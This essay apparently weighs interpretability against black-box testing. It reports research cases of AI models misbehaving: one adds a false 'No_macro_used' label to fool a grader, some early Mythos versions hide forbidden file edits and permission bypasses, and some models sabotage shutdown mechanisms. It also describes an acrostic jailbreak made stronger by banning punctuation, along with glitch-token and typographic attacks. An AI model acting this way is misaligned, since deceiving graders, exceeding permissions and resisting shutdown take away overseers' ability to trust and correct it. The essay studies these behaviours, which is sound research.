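Internal readings have also supplied accounts of why models misbehave. The best known concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to complete a task without macros (small programs embedded in a document). It used one anyway and put the line `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. akulakov notes in *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* that nothing else in the code used this variable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead an automatic grader, and that none of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

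The transcript already showed most of what was wrong, since the script used a macro but was labelled as not using one. The transcript didn't show whether the model wrote the false label for a grader or, say, added it out of habit before changing its approach. The NLA's description supports the first explanation, but such descriptions can be false. Researchers could check from outside by running the task many times, sometimes telling the model that a person will read every line and sometimes that a program will scan the file. If the false label appeared mostly in the second case, the grader explanation would look much stronger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such check for this case.

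They did something similar in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt saying that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one. Comparing these inputs and outputs is enough to show that the promised reward caused the disobedience. The NLA's output also suggested that the model suspected an alignment test and was considering both odd and even answers.

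In one case, looking inside a model made its behaviour seem less dishonest. Anthropic's automated behavioural tests had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what its tools returned. When a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote the number, which the researchers interpreted as the model noticing the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. Circuit tracing, a second internal method, supported this.

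Outside testing found the behaviour, and the internal work helped explain it. A tester could have investigated the explanation from outside by giving the model sums too hard to do without a calculator. If the model had been relying on its own answer, it should then start reporting the tool's answer. The study doesn't include that experiment.

Early versions of Mythos Preview also hid their misbehaviour in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. The blogger kenhuangus describes three cases. One version obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method and tried to disguise how accurate it was. Another changed files it had no permission to edit and kept the changes out of the project's history, which is hard to do by accident. A third disguised an attempt to get around a block on its permissions. All of this is visible in the models' behaviour.

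Anthropic nevertheless includes internal analyses of such cover-ups in that model's system card. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, lists SAE features that Anthropic labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". For Mythos 5, Anthropic goes further and concludes from internal analyses that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them.

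This matters because clearer instructions could help a model that thinks it has permission, but wouldn't be enough for one that knows it doesn't. But a feature for wrongdoing could be active just because the model recognises that the action *looks* like wrongdoing, much as a locksmith opening a customer's door might think of burglary. The tools also did poorly at identifying causes in CHIVE, which is another reason for caution. A tester could explicitly permit the action in half the runs and forbid it in the other half. If the model did it equally often either way, a mistaken belief about permission would be a very unlikely explanation. Anthropic's summary of the Mythos 5 findings doesn't mention such a comparison.

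### Why models resisted shutdown

The most instructive study of a motive came from interpretability researchers who didn't look inside the model. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that increasingly firm instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

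Many people wondered whether the models had something like a survival instinct. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, began by reading the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. Whenever the model did not comply with an instruction to allow shutdown, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. The same user had given it two conflicting instructions. The researchers then changed the instructions, and *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* gives the results for 1,000 runs of each version.

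| What the researchers told Gemini | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs, but the other 93% weren't necessarily sabotage. The researchers counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

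Conflicting instructions explain these results much better than a strong wish to survive does, since the threat of being wiped made no difference. The results don't rule out a weak wish to survive. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and Google DeepMind accepts that resistance might return in a modified setting.

Test awareness also complicates this case. In the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle 33% of the time without advance warning and 89% of the time with it. If a model thinks it is solving a puzzle about avoiding shutdown, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if the shutdown were real.

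A commenter under the post objected that this misses the worrying part: staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a capable model will tend to find reasons to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. An explicit order may outweigh that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an order for every harmful shortcut. Someone replied that the experiment is fully consistent with a model resisting because shutdown would stop its current task, but gives no extra evidence that training has given it a general tendency to preserve itself. The first commenter doubted that these two explanations are really different, because a model that thinks further ahead would find the same reasoning useful in more situations.

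Palisade has replied that it never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that it agrees with Nanda that they resisted largely to finish their task. But it disputes that clear instructions fully solve the problem, because the same wording about precedence didn't eliminate resistance in every model it tried. Its later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important rules there. Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's prompts.

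Both the shutdown study and the work on Sonnet 4.5 fit Google DeepMind's advice to try the simplest methods first. Its list of simple methods includes both black-box ones, such as prompting and reading the chain of thought, and white-box ones, such as steering and probing. The shutdown study used a clearer instruction, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 used a steering vector made from two sentences, which did at least as well as features from an expensive SAE.

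The shutdown case would have been hard to settle by looking inside the model, for the same reason that most tools failed in Pando. A model that has just read a shutdown warning will represent shutdown whether or not that affects what it does next. Changing the instructions tested what affected the model's behaviour. But Palisade points out that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes or produces almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the experimenters looked. Palisade says that it came across shutdown resistance in roughly the second thing it tried.

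## Can experiments on inputs recover the mechanisms that circuit studies reported?

Changing Gemini's instructions explained much of why it resisted shutdown, because the question was which part of the prompt its behaviour depended on. It should be much harder to learn from prompts how a model computes an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced several such computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its best-known examples concern rhyme, addition and a false explanation the model gave.

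Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing, in which a second network imitates part of Claude's computation using 30 million features. The method produces a graph of how those features influence one another. Because the graph describes the imitation and not Claude itself, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by steering Claude with the features and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Circuit tracing gave investigators no reliable help in Pando. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes.

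### Does a model choose its rhyme in advance?

The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. The researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

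When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", but only if they added it at the line break. They added the feature for either "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

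Planning of this kind should be detectable in the text, because the earlier words of the line should make the rhyming word more likely. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested this using only outputs. They had 23 open-weight models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, complete couplets in ten different rhymes. They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. One fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", from a couplet whose first line ended in "brick". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhymes appeared.

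The subject of the poem could explain some of this. First lines that end in "night" are presumably often about darkness, so their second lines would be too, and "light" would be a likely ending even if the model did not prepare for the rhyme. A cleaner test would change only the end of the first line, for example from "had to grab it" to "had to bite". The tester would collect second lines for both versions, remove their last words and have a reader guess which first line each one followed. With 400 lines, guessing at random would average 50% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so a score of 60% would be clear evidence that the required rhyme had affected the words before it.

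Maar and colleagues did something similar by keeping the first lines the same and steering the activations at the end of each line towards a different rhyme. The new second lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. This controls for the subject better, though a vector averaged over many lines that rhyme with "night" may carry some of their subject. Steering also requires access to activations.

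A simpler outside test uses grammar. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right for both articles. In a similar task, smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

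These outputs show that the larger model's choice of article depends on the noun it is about to write, but not how. The model might have learned "an accountant" as a single phrase, or its "accountant" features might directly raise the probability of "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested for a direct effect by strengthening the noun's features while holding all the others fixed. Holding the others fixed removed the benefit of strengthening the noun's features, so these must work largely through other features that promote the article. No change to the prompt could have held those other features fixed. Hanna and Ameisen also argue against the single-phrase explanation by pointing out that models plan in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less plausible as a memorised unit.

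#### The same rhymes from different places

Later studies found that models can write similar couplets through different mechanisms. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line seems to lead to its last word as naturally as Claude's does. But the features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, and the researchers found no planning by their criteria.

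Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models keep the rhyme. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme switched the ending to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. In those two models, replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did have an effect, so they were still using that word even though the line break also contained information about the rhyme.

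In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) initially reported partly replicating the Claude result in two small open models, where steering worked at only one token. But that token was the last one in the prompt. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin added that changing the line break had no effect in these models.

The studies also disagree about how much the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in larger Qwen3 models by steering, but the words written under steering didn't help the model produce the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues found some preparation in every model they tested, including Qwen3 models. The results may differ because Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model filled in the last word. The steering alone could have been enough to produce the rhyme, hiding a small contribution from the earlier words. Maar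 and colleagues removed the first line, so in their unsteered test only the rest of the second line could help the model find the rhyme.

The output test came after the work on Claude and started from the same idea. It recovered the claim that models prepare for a rhyme, and did so for many more models than anyone had traced. It could not have recovered the claim about the line break, which holds for some models but not for others that rhyme just as readily.

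### Two routes to a sum

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to add 36 and 59 using two groups of features in parallel. One estimates that the answer is around 92. The other works out the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. Asking the model would have produced the wrong mechanism, because when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

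Lindsey and colleagues identified these features by running all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotting where each feature was active. They also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, Claude had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998.

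A tester could change the volume number in a citation and see the model's predicted year change with it. That would show that the model does some kind of addition to date a citation, but not that it uses the same component for citations and plain sums.

Mistakes could reveal more. Suppose the last digit is always right, but the estimate of the size is off by $\varepsilon$. If the model picks the number nearest to its estimate that has the right last digit, its answer to a sum $s$ will be

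$$\hat{s} = s + 10 \times \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)$$

Small errors in the estimate don't change the answer, and somewhat larger ones make it exactly ten too high or too low. Mistakes in the school method can also make the answer wrong by ten, but whether it is too high or too low depends on the sum.

| Sum | Correct answer | Size misjudged | Carry forgotten, or added by mistake |
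|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 or 105 | 85 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | 76 or 96 | 96 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum fits both methods, but 105 fits only the parallel method, and so does an answer of 76 to the second sum. A model that had memorised each sum separately should show neither pattern. Answers with a wrong last digit, such as 94, wouldn't help to distinguish the two methods, since either could produce them.

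With only 10,000 sums, a tester could try every one. But a good model may make too few mistakes on two-digit sums to show a pattern. Output probabilities would help, because a model that correctly answers 86 may still give 76 a higher probability than 75 or 77. Longer numbers would produce more mistakes, but the model might handle them differently.

Even a clear pattern of errors would not fully identify the mechanism. A model could look up the last digit in a memorised table, or compute it by rotating around a clock face with ten hours, much as the small network described earlier did with its own sums. If both methods always give the right digit, the model's answers, including its mistakes, would be the same either way. Lindsey and colleagues tested their account with interventions rather than error patterns, and their evidence for a table comes from features that respond to particular pairs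 of digits.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another of their examples, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it could not do. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, as if it had calculated it. The graph suggested that Claude had worked backward from the user's 4, choosing a number that would give 4 when it multiplied by 5 in the next step. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely.

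Claude's answer alone would not have raised suspicion, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. The evidence that Claude was working backwards comes from comparing prompts. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. In a problem Claude could do, involving the square root of 0.64, it correctly found that the square root of 64 is 8 whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

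Changing the suggested answer is an experiment on inputs alone, and researchers had done this well before anyone traced this circuit. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Maar and colleagues cite this work and *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, as evidence that the problem also affects newer reasoning models. Researchers therefore first learned from outside that a model may write its reasoning to justify an answer it was given. Lindsey and colleagues chose their prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and say that this makes their test easier than a real audit.

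The new part is the arithmetic by which Claude got from 4 to 0.8. A tester could look for that from outside by changing the multiplier as well as the suggested answer. If Claude works backwards, a suggestion of 3 with a multiplier of 5 should produce a cosine of 0.6, and a suggestion of 4 with a multiplier of 8 should produce 0.5. A suggestion of 9 with a multiplier of 5 would require an impossible cosine of 1.8, and the tester could check whether Claude wrote it anyway. If the stated cosine equalled the suggestion divided by the multiplier in a few dozen such cases, that would be hard to explain unless Claude was working backwards.

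Outside methods recover more of the mechanism than usual here because the model writes down an intermediate step. A rhyming couplet has no such written step, because the model doesn't write "rabbit" until the end of the line.

Maar and colleagues go further and treat these justifications as hidden planning, because the model must already be considering the suggested answer when it begins to reason. I think a changed answer is not enough evidence for this, since the suggestion is in the prompt and the model can refer back to it at every step.

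The graph also doesn't show why Claude used the suggestion at all. The method doesn't explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt over another, which Lindsey and colleagues describe as a missing piece. Varying the prompt could help explain this. A tester could have the user claim to be a mathematician in some runs and admit to guessing in others, and see when Claude stops working backwards from the suggestion.

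### Internal explanations that suggest new prompts

Tracing can also lead to a prompt nobody had thought to try. In one jailbreak, the user hid a forbidden word in the initials of other words. Claude spelled the word out and began to comply, but refused when it reached its second sentence. The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped trigger the refusal, so the researchers told Claude not to use punctuation. The jailbreak then worked somewhat better. The idea for this test came from looking inside the model, although a careful reader of many transcripts might have noticed that the refusals came at the start of a sentence, and anyone can repeat the test.

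People had already found, by asking, that some models said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. In 2024, the research lab Transluce proposed an internal explanation. It reported that in a Llama model the question activated neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.8. Transluce also reported that switching off such neurons could correct the answer.

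That intervention shows that the neurons contributed to the mistake, but several explanations still fit. Software versions also put 9.11 after 9.8, and a model might compare 11 with 8 as whole numbers. Prompts could help distinguish some of these explanations. There is no month 213 and no book of the Bible with 213 chapters, so if dates and verses cause the mistake, it should be much rarer when the model compares 213.11 with 213.8. If it is just as common, the whole-number explanation looks better. Writing 9.80 instead of 9.8 would be a poor test because it makes the decimal comparison easier and reverses the order of the whole numbers.

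### A board inside a list of moves

An older case shows what outside tests can add after researchers have found something inside a model. In 2023, Li and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) describes how they nevertheless found a representation of the board in its activations and used interventions to test whether it affected the model's predictions. Ma and Rui note that Nanda and colleagues later found a linear version of this representation that researchers could also manipulate. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models.

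A probe's average accuracy can make the board it recovers look more complete than it is. If a probe read each of the 64 squares correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole board right only 27% of the time. Recovering the board also doesn't show that the model always uses it to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed tests that use sequences instead of activations. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that tracks the game should allow the same continuations after each. If two orders lead to different positions, some continuation should be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should recognise that difference. A model that usually suggests legal next moves can still fail both tests.

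When detours forced games off their expected course, a model trained on synthetic games continued to play almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Street-navigation models trained on random or synthetic data likewise produced a more coherent picture of the streets than those trained on real data. In logic puzzles about seating arrangements, no language model scored above 0.60 on recognising differences between situations, whereas a true model of the puzzle would score 1.00. Language models could still do well on puzzles that specified the whole arrangement.

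The sequence tests can therefore expose an incoherent world model without access to activations. They are less informative when a model passes. The synthetic-data model might store a board and update it after each move, or it might recompute the relevant squares from the full list of moves each time. Both methods would allow the same continuations, and only the probes and interventions provide evidence about which one the model uses.

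### When different mechanisms give the same outputs

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Sion gives the example of someone who turns left at a junction. They may have compared both routes, followed a habit or applied a simple rule, and an observer who sees only the turn can't tell which.

More observations often help, but rhyme shows that they may not be enough. Imagine a planner that first picks an ending $z$ and then writes a line leading up to it. An improviser never picks an ending. It chooses each word $w_t$ by averaging over the endings that are still possible, given the words so far:

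$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = \sum_z p(z \mid w_{<t})\; p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, z)$$

Suppose the planner picks "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" 30% of the time, and writes "like" in 80% of its "rabbit" lines and 10% of its "habit" lines. The improviser then writes "like" with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. After writing "like", it picks "rabbit" with a probability of 0.56 / 0.59, or about 95%, which is also the share of the planner's "like" lines that use "rabbit". Each possible line has the same probability under both methods, so we couldn't tell them apart however many couplets we collected.

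The improviser still has to take possible endings into account, so the output test by Maar and colleagues can provide evidence that a model doesn't ignore the rhyme until the last word, but it can't show that the model has settled on one ending. The graph of Claude doesn't quite show that either, since features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break.

Most rival mechanisms would produce different outputs on some inputs, but those inputs can be hard to find. If two proposed mechanisms give different answers to one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing every difference. A tester who knows both proposals can choose a prompt on which they differ, as with 213.11 and 213.8. A circuit study can therefore help outside testers by supplying a specific proposal to test, even if that proposal turns out to be wrong.

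Looking inside a model rules out some explanations but rarely leaves just one. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that perfectly reproduced a model's behaviour, and several algorithms that perfectly matched its internal computation by current standards. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that discovery methods can recover circuits with different structures for the same computation, so two circuits that look different may not be rival explanations.

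Probes have a related weakness. Sion tried to read from a model's activations the route it had not chosen in a simple text world. The probe got both members of a pair of worlds right only 2.0% of the time, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given just the text and the model's choice. A follow-up experiment showed that even a successful probe could have been misleading, because the other route could be inferred from the chosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which elimination would not work, and the probe scored 52.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Sion points out that this probe's failure to find a representation of the other route doesn't show that the model had none.

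## Were glitch tokens and typographic attacks reachable by simple tests or data search?

Two older discoveries, glitch tokens and typographic attacks, are simple faults: the model handles particular inputs badly, and anyone who tries those inputs will see it. They are much easier to test for than how a model plans a rhyme, which prompts often can't settle because several mechanisms would write the same couplets. Researchers found both faults while looking inside models, but a tester could have tried nearly every relevant input for either one within hours.

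### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) came across glitch tokens while developing a way to generate prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. Their method relied on tokens with similar meanings having similar embeddings. To check this, they clustered the embeddings of GPT-2's vocabulary, then looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about.

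The same few odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens lie unusually close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the smallest embeddings.

Searching the web for the strings explained very little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about them. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". Another GPT-3 model responded to such strings with evasions, insults and misspellings. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it sometimes answered "You are a banana." Some of the tokens also produced varying answers at a setting that should have made the answers identical.

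The clue that led to glitch tokens came from a model's embeddings, which are part of its weights, so the method was white-box. But anyone who typed in the right string could see the bizarre behaviour they caused.

### How a token can miss its training

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary before they train the model. A program repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text into a new token, so a string that is frequent in the sample gets its own token. Fragments of longer strings also remain in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090.

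The developers then train the model, often on different and more carefully selected text. If a string hardly ever occurs in that text, training hardly changes its embedding. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, $L$ the error that training reduces, $x_i$ the token at position $i$ and $h_i$ the vector that the model receives there. In a model that uses embeddings only for reading its input,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{i:\,x_i = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

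The gradient for a token's embedding is a sum over the positions where that token occurs in the training data. If the token never occurs, the gradient is zero and the embedding stays close to its random starting values. When a user later types the string, the model receives a vector it was never trained on.

Training does affect the output side, because it makes the unused token a little less probable whenever the next token is something else, so the model learns never to write it. A commenter under Rumbelow and Watkins' post pointed out that this would explain why models can't repeat these strings, since they have trouble both reading and writing them.

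GPT-2 is a more complicated case because it uses the same embeddings for reading and writing tokens, so the embedding of an unused token does change. The commenter suspected that this partly explained the clustering results. A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports that the odd tokens were closest to the average embedding in GPT-2's smallest version and in GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. In GPT-2's largest version, they tended to be as far from the average as possible, so someone who had learned from the other two models to search near it would have looked in the wrong place.

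### Where the strings came from

Another commenter found several of the names, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", in a list on the code-sharing site GitHub. They were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards by posting one number after another. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) describes a similar case, in which GPT-4 misread " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string probably comes from the user davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts in r/counting.

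The counting probably made the usernames common in the text used to build the vocabulary. Posts that contain only a number are also obvious candidates for filtering before a model is trained. ChatGPT read " TheNitromeFan" as "182", which suggests that the name appeared a few times among numbers in its training data. Other glitch tokens, such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", look like pieces of code from online shops.

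People used the data to explain the glitch tokens only after finding them, but they could have searched the data first. The commenter who explained the mechanism counted 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary that never occur in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Others, such as " petertodd", were extremely rare. Such a count takes one pass through the text and produces a list of candidate glitch tokens without running a model.

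### Trying the whole vocabulary

Rumbelow and Watkins then ran the obvious outside test, asking the model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and comparing the answers with the originals. With one prompt per token, at ten queries a second, this takes about 84 minutes.

A simple program ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. The researchers then gave ChatGPT the rest in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list, which left 374. They classed about 133 as truly weird and the other 241 as merely confused. The confused ones were mostly parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics".

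One of the strangest of the 141 weird tokens on the final list is " petertodd". When asked to repeat it, GPT-3 once spelled out "nothing is fair in this world of madness". The token isn't among the 50 closest to the average embedding in GPT-J, so a researcher who had prompted the model with only those 50 would have missed it.

The test uses nothing from inside the model, and GPT-2's vocabulary had been public since 2019. Yet Rumbelow and Watkins describe the failure as previously undocumented. The test takes only an hour and a half, but it went unused for about four years, presumably because nobody expected a language model to fail at repeating a word. Rumbelow and Watkins tried it because of what they saw in the embeddings.

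### Newer models and secret weights

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use a different vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI has published the list of tokens but not the models' weights, so outsiders couldn't repeat the clustering. The forum post *SmartyHeaderCode* describes a program that tested tokens 98,000 to 99,999 through prompts. The program found more glitch tokens, along with a fair number of false alarms in which the model failed to repeat a string for some uninteresting reason.

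In May 2023, *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens* extended this to tokens 70,000 to 97,999. The author pasted lists of tokens into the free version of ChatGPT, asked it to repeat them, and used a short script to find any that were missing. Longer lists made ChatGPT more likely to refuse or stray from the task, so the author used 200 tokens at a time. At that size, 28,000 tokens take about 140 prompts. The search found 49 tokens that ChatGPT struggled to repeat. One of them, " ForCanBeConverted", seemed to mean a different word each time.

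These people first found the individual tokens from outside the model, but they got the idea from the earlier work. Their success is therefore weak evidence that someone would have discovered the phenomenon without looking inside a model.

Long lists can also miss glitch tokens or create false alarms. In the second search, the author noticed that ordinary tokens sometimes began to behave like glitch tokens after repeated use of glitch tokens in the same conversation. Retesting the suspects one at a time in fresh conversations, as the author did, helps rule out these false alarms.

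Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used a model's weights to pick out tokens that looked undertrained, then used prompts to check whether the model could produce them. For OLMo, an open model, they also ran the prompt test on the whole vocabulary, which shows how well the two methods agree.

| Tokens prompted | Number tested | Confirmed as undertrained |
|---|---|---|
| Those selected from the weights | 993 | 175 |
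| The vocabulary as a whole | 49,575 | 191 |

The researchers used the model's weights to select 993 suspect tokens, about 2% of the total. Testing these with prompts found 175 of the 191 confirmed cases (92%), while a random 2% would have included about four. But the other 818 suspects passed the prompt test, so the weights alone were a poor guide to which tokens the model would fail on. Selecting tokens this way also missed 16 that prompting found.

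So using the weights reduces the number of queries by 98%, but it isn't necessary. The reduction matters to someone who has to check a new model every week. For a single audit, running 49,575 short prompts is practical, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on prompts for closed models anyway.

They also traced some undertrained tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single documents. A string can evidently enter the vocabulary because one file repeats it many times. Someone with the data could look for such strings before training the model by counting how many documents each token appears in.

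### A paper label on an apple

The second discovery involves CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a list of written labels and picks the closest match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP that respond to an object, to a drawing or symbol of it, and to its written name. They then showed that writing on or near an object could change how CLIP classified it.

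The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's examples, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

In its announcement, OpenAI presents the attack as a consequence of what it found inside CLIP. It explains that images of text can often control the neurons' activity, which provides a simple way to attack the model. OpenAI also believed that earlier systems had not shown this weakness. The announcement is good evidence that the researchers closely connected the attack with the neurons, but it doesn't establish that they thought of the attack only after finding the neurons, or that others would have needed to find them.

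Someone would almost certainly have discovered without looking inside CLIP that it could mistake an apple for an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod". CLIP learned from images and their accompanying text, and a photograph of a shop sign or a cereal box often contains words that also appear in its caption. Anyone who thought about this might have wondered what would happen if the object and the writing disagreed, and could have tested it with a pen and paper. Someone trying out the model might also have found the problem by accident, with a photograph that happened to contain a sign. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" appeared about two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, so outsiders had little time to find the problem first.

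OpenAI's poodle example is harder to find by trial and error. Adding dollar signs to the picture activated a finance neuron in CLIP, and the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. A tester who only tried writing the names of other objects would have missed this attack, because dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank". The neuron responds to several things related to money, so examining it could suggest both the symbol and the mistake.

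Even so, a fairly small search could find the attack. If CLIP has to choose among 1,000 labels, a program could write each label on a copy of the same photograph, then do the same with another 1,000 common symbols and words, making 2,000 images in all. A tester would see that dollar signs produce "piggy bank" without knowing that a finance neuron was involved, although a list of such mistakes might suggest that CLIP had learned some general idea of money.

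A careful test should also include a blank label, because covering part of an apple may itself lower the probability CLIP assigns to "apple." Comparing the blank label with one that has "iPod" written on it isolates the effect of the word. This is close to occlusion saliency, except that the tester adds something to the picture instead of hiding part of it.

The same photographs can be used to test any later model that accepts images, whether or not anyone has studied its neurons. If a tester tried 200 objects with misleading labels and the model classified them all correctly, its true failure rate on similar pictures would probably be below 1.5%.

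### When Claude answered in Russian

In a recent case, faulty training data caused early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Korean or another language. Anthropic says its natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, helped its researchers find the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the reply, but the NLA's descriptions already mentioned Russian before that word. The researchers then replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

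In each of five conversations that ended in different languages, the NLA's descriptions referred to the final language well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language.

The fixation led the researchers to suspect untranslated answers in the training data, and they later found matching examples, in which foreign-language prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. This supports their explanation, though retraining the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

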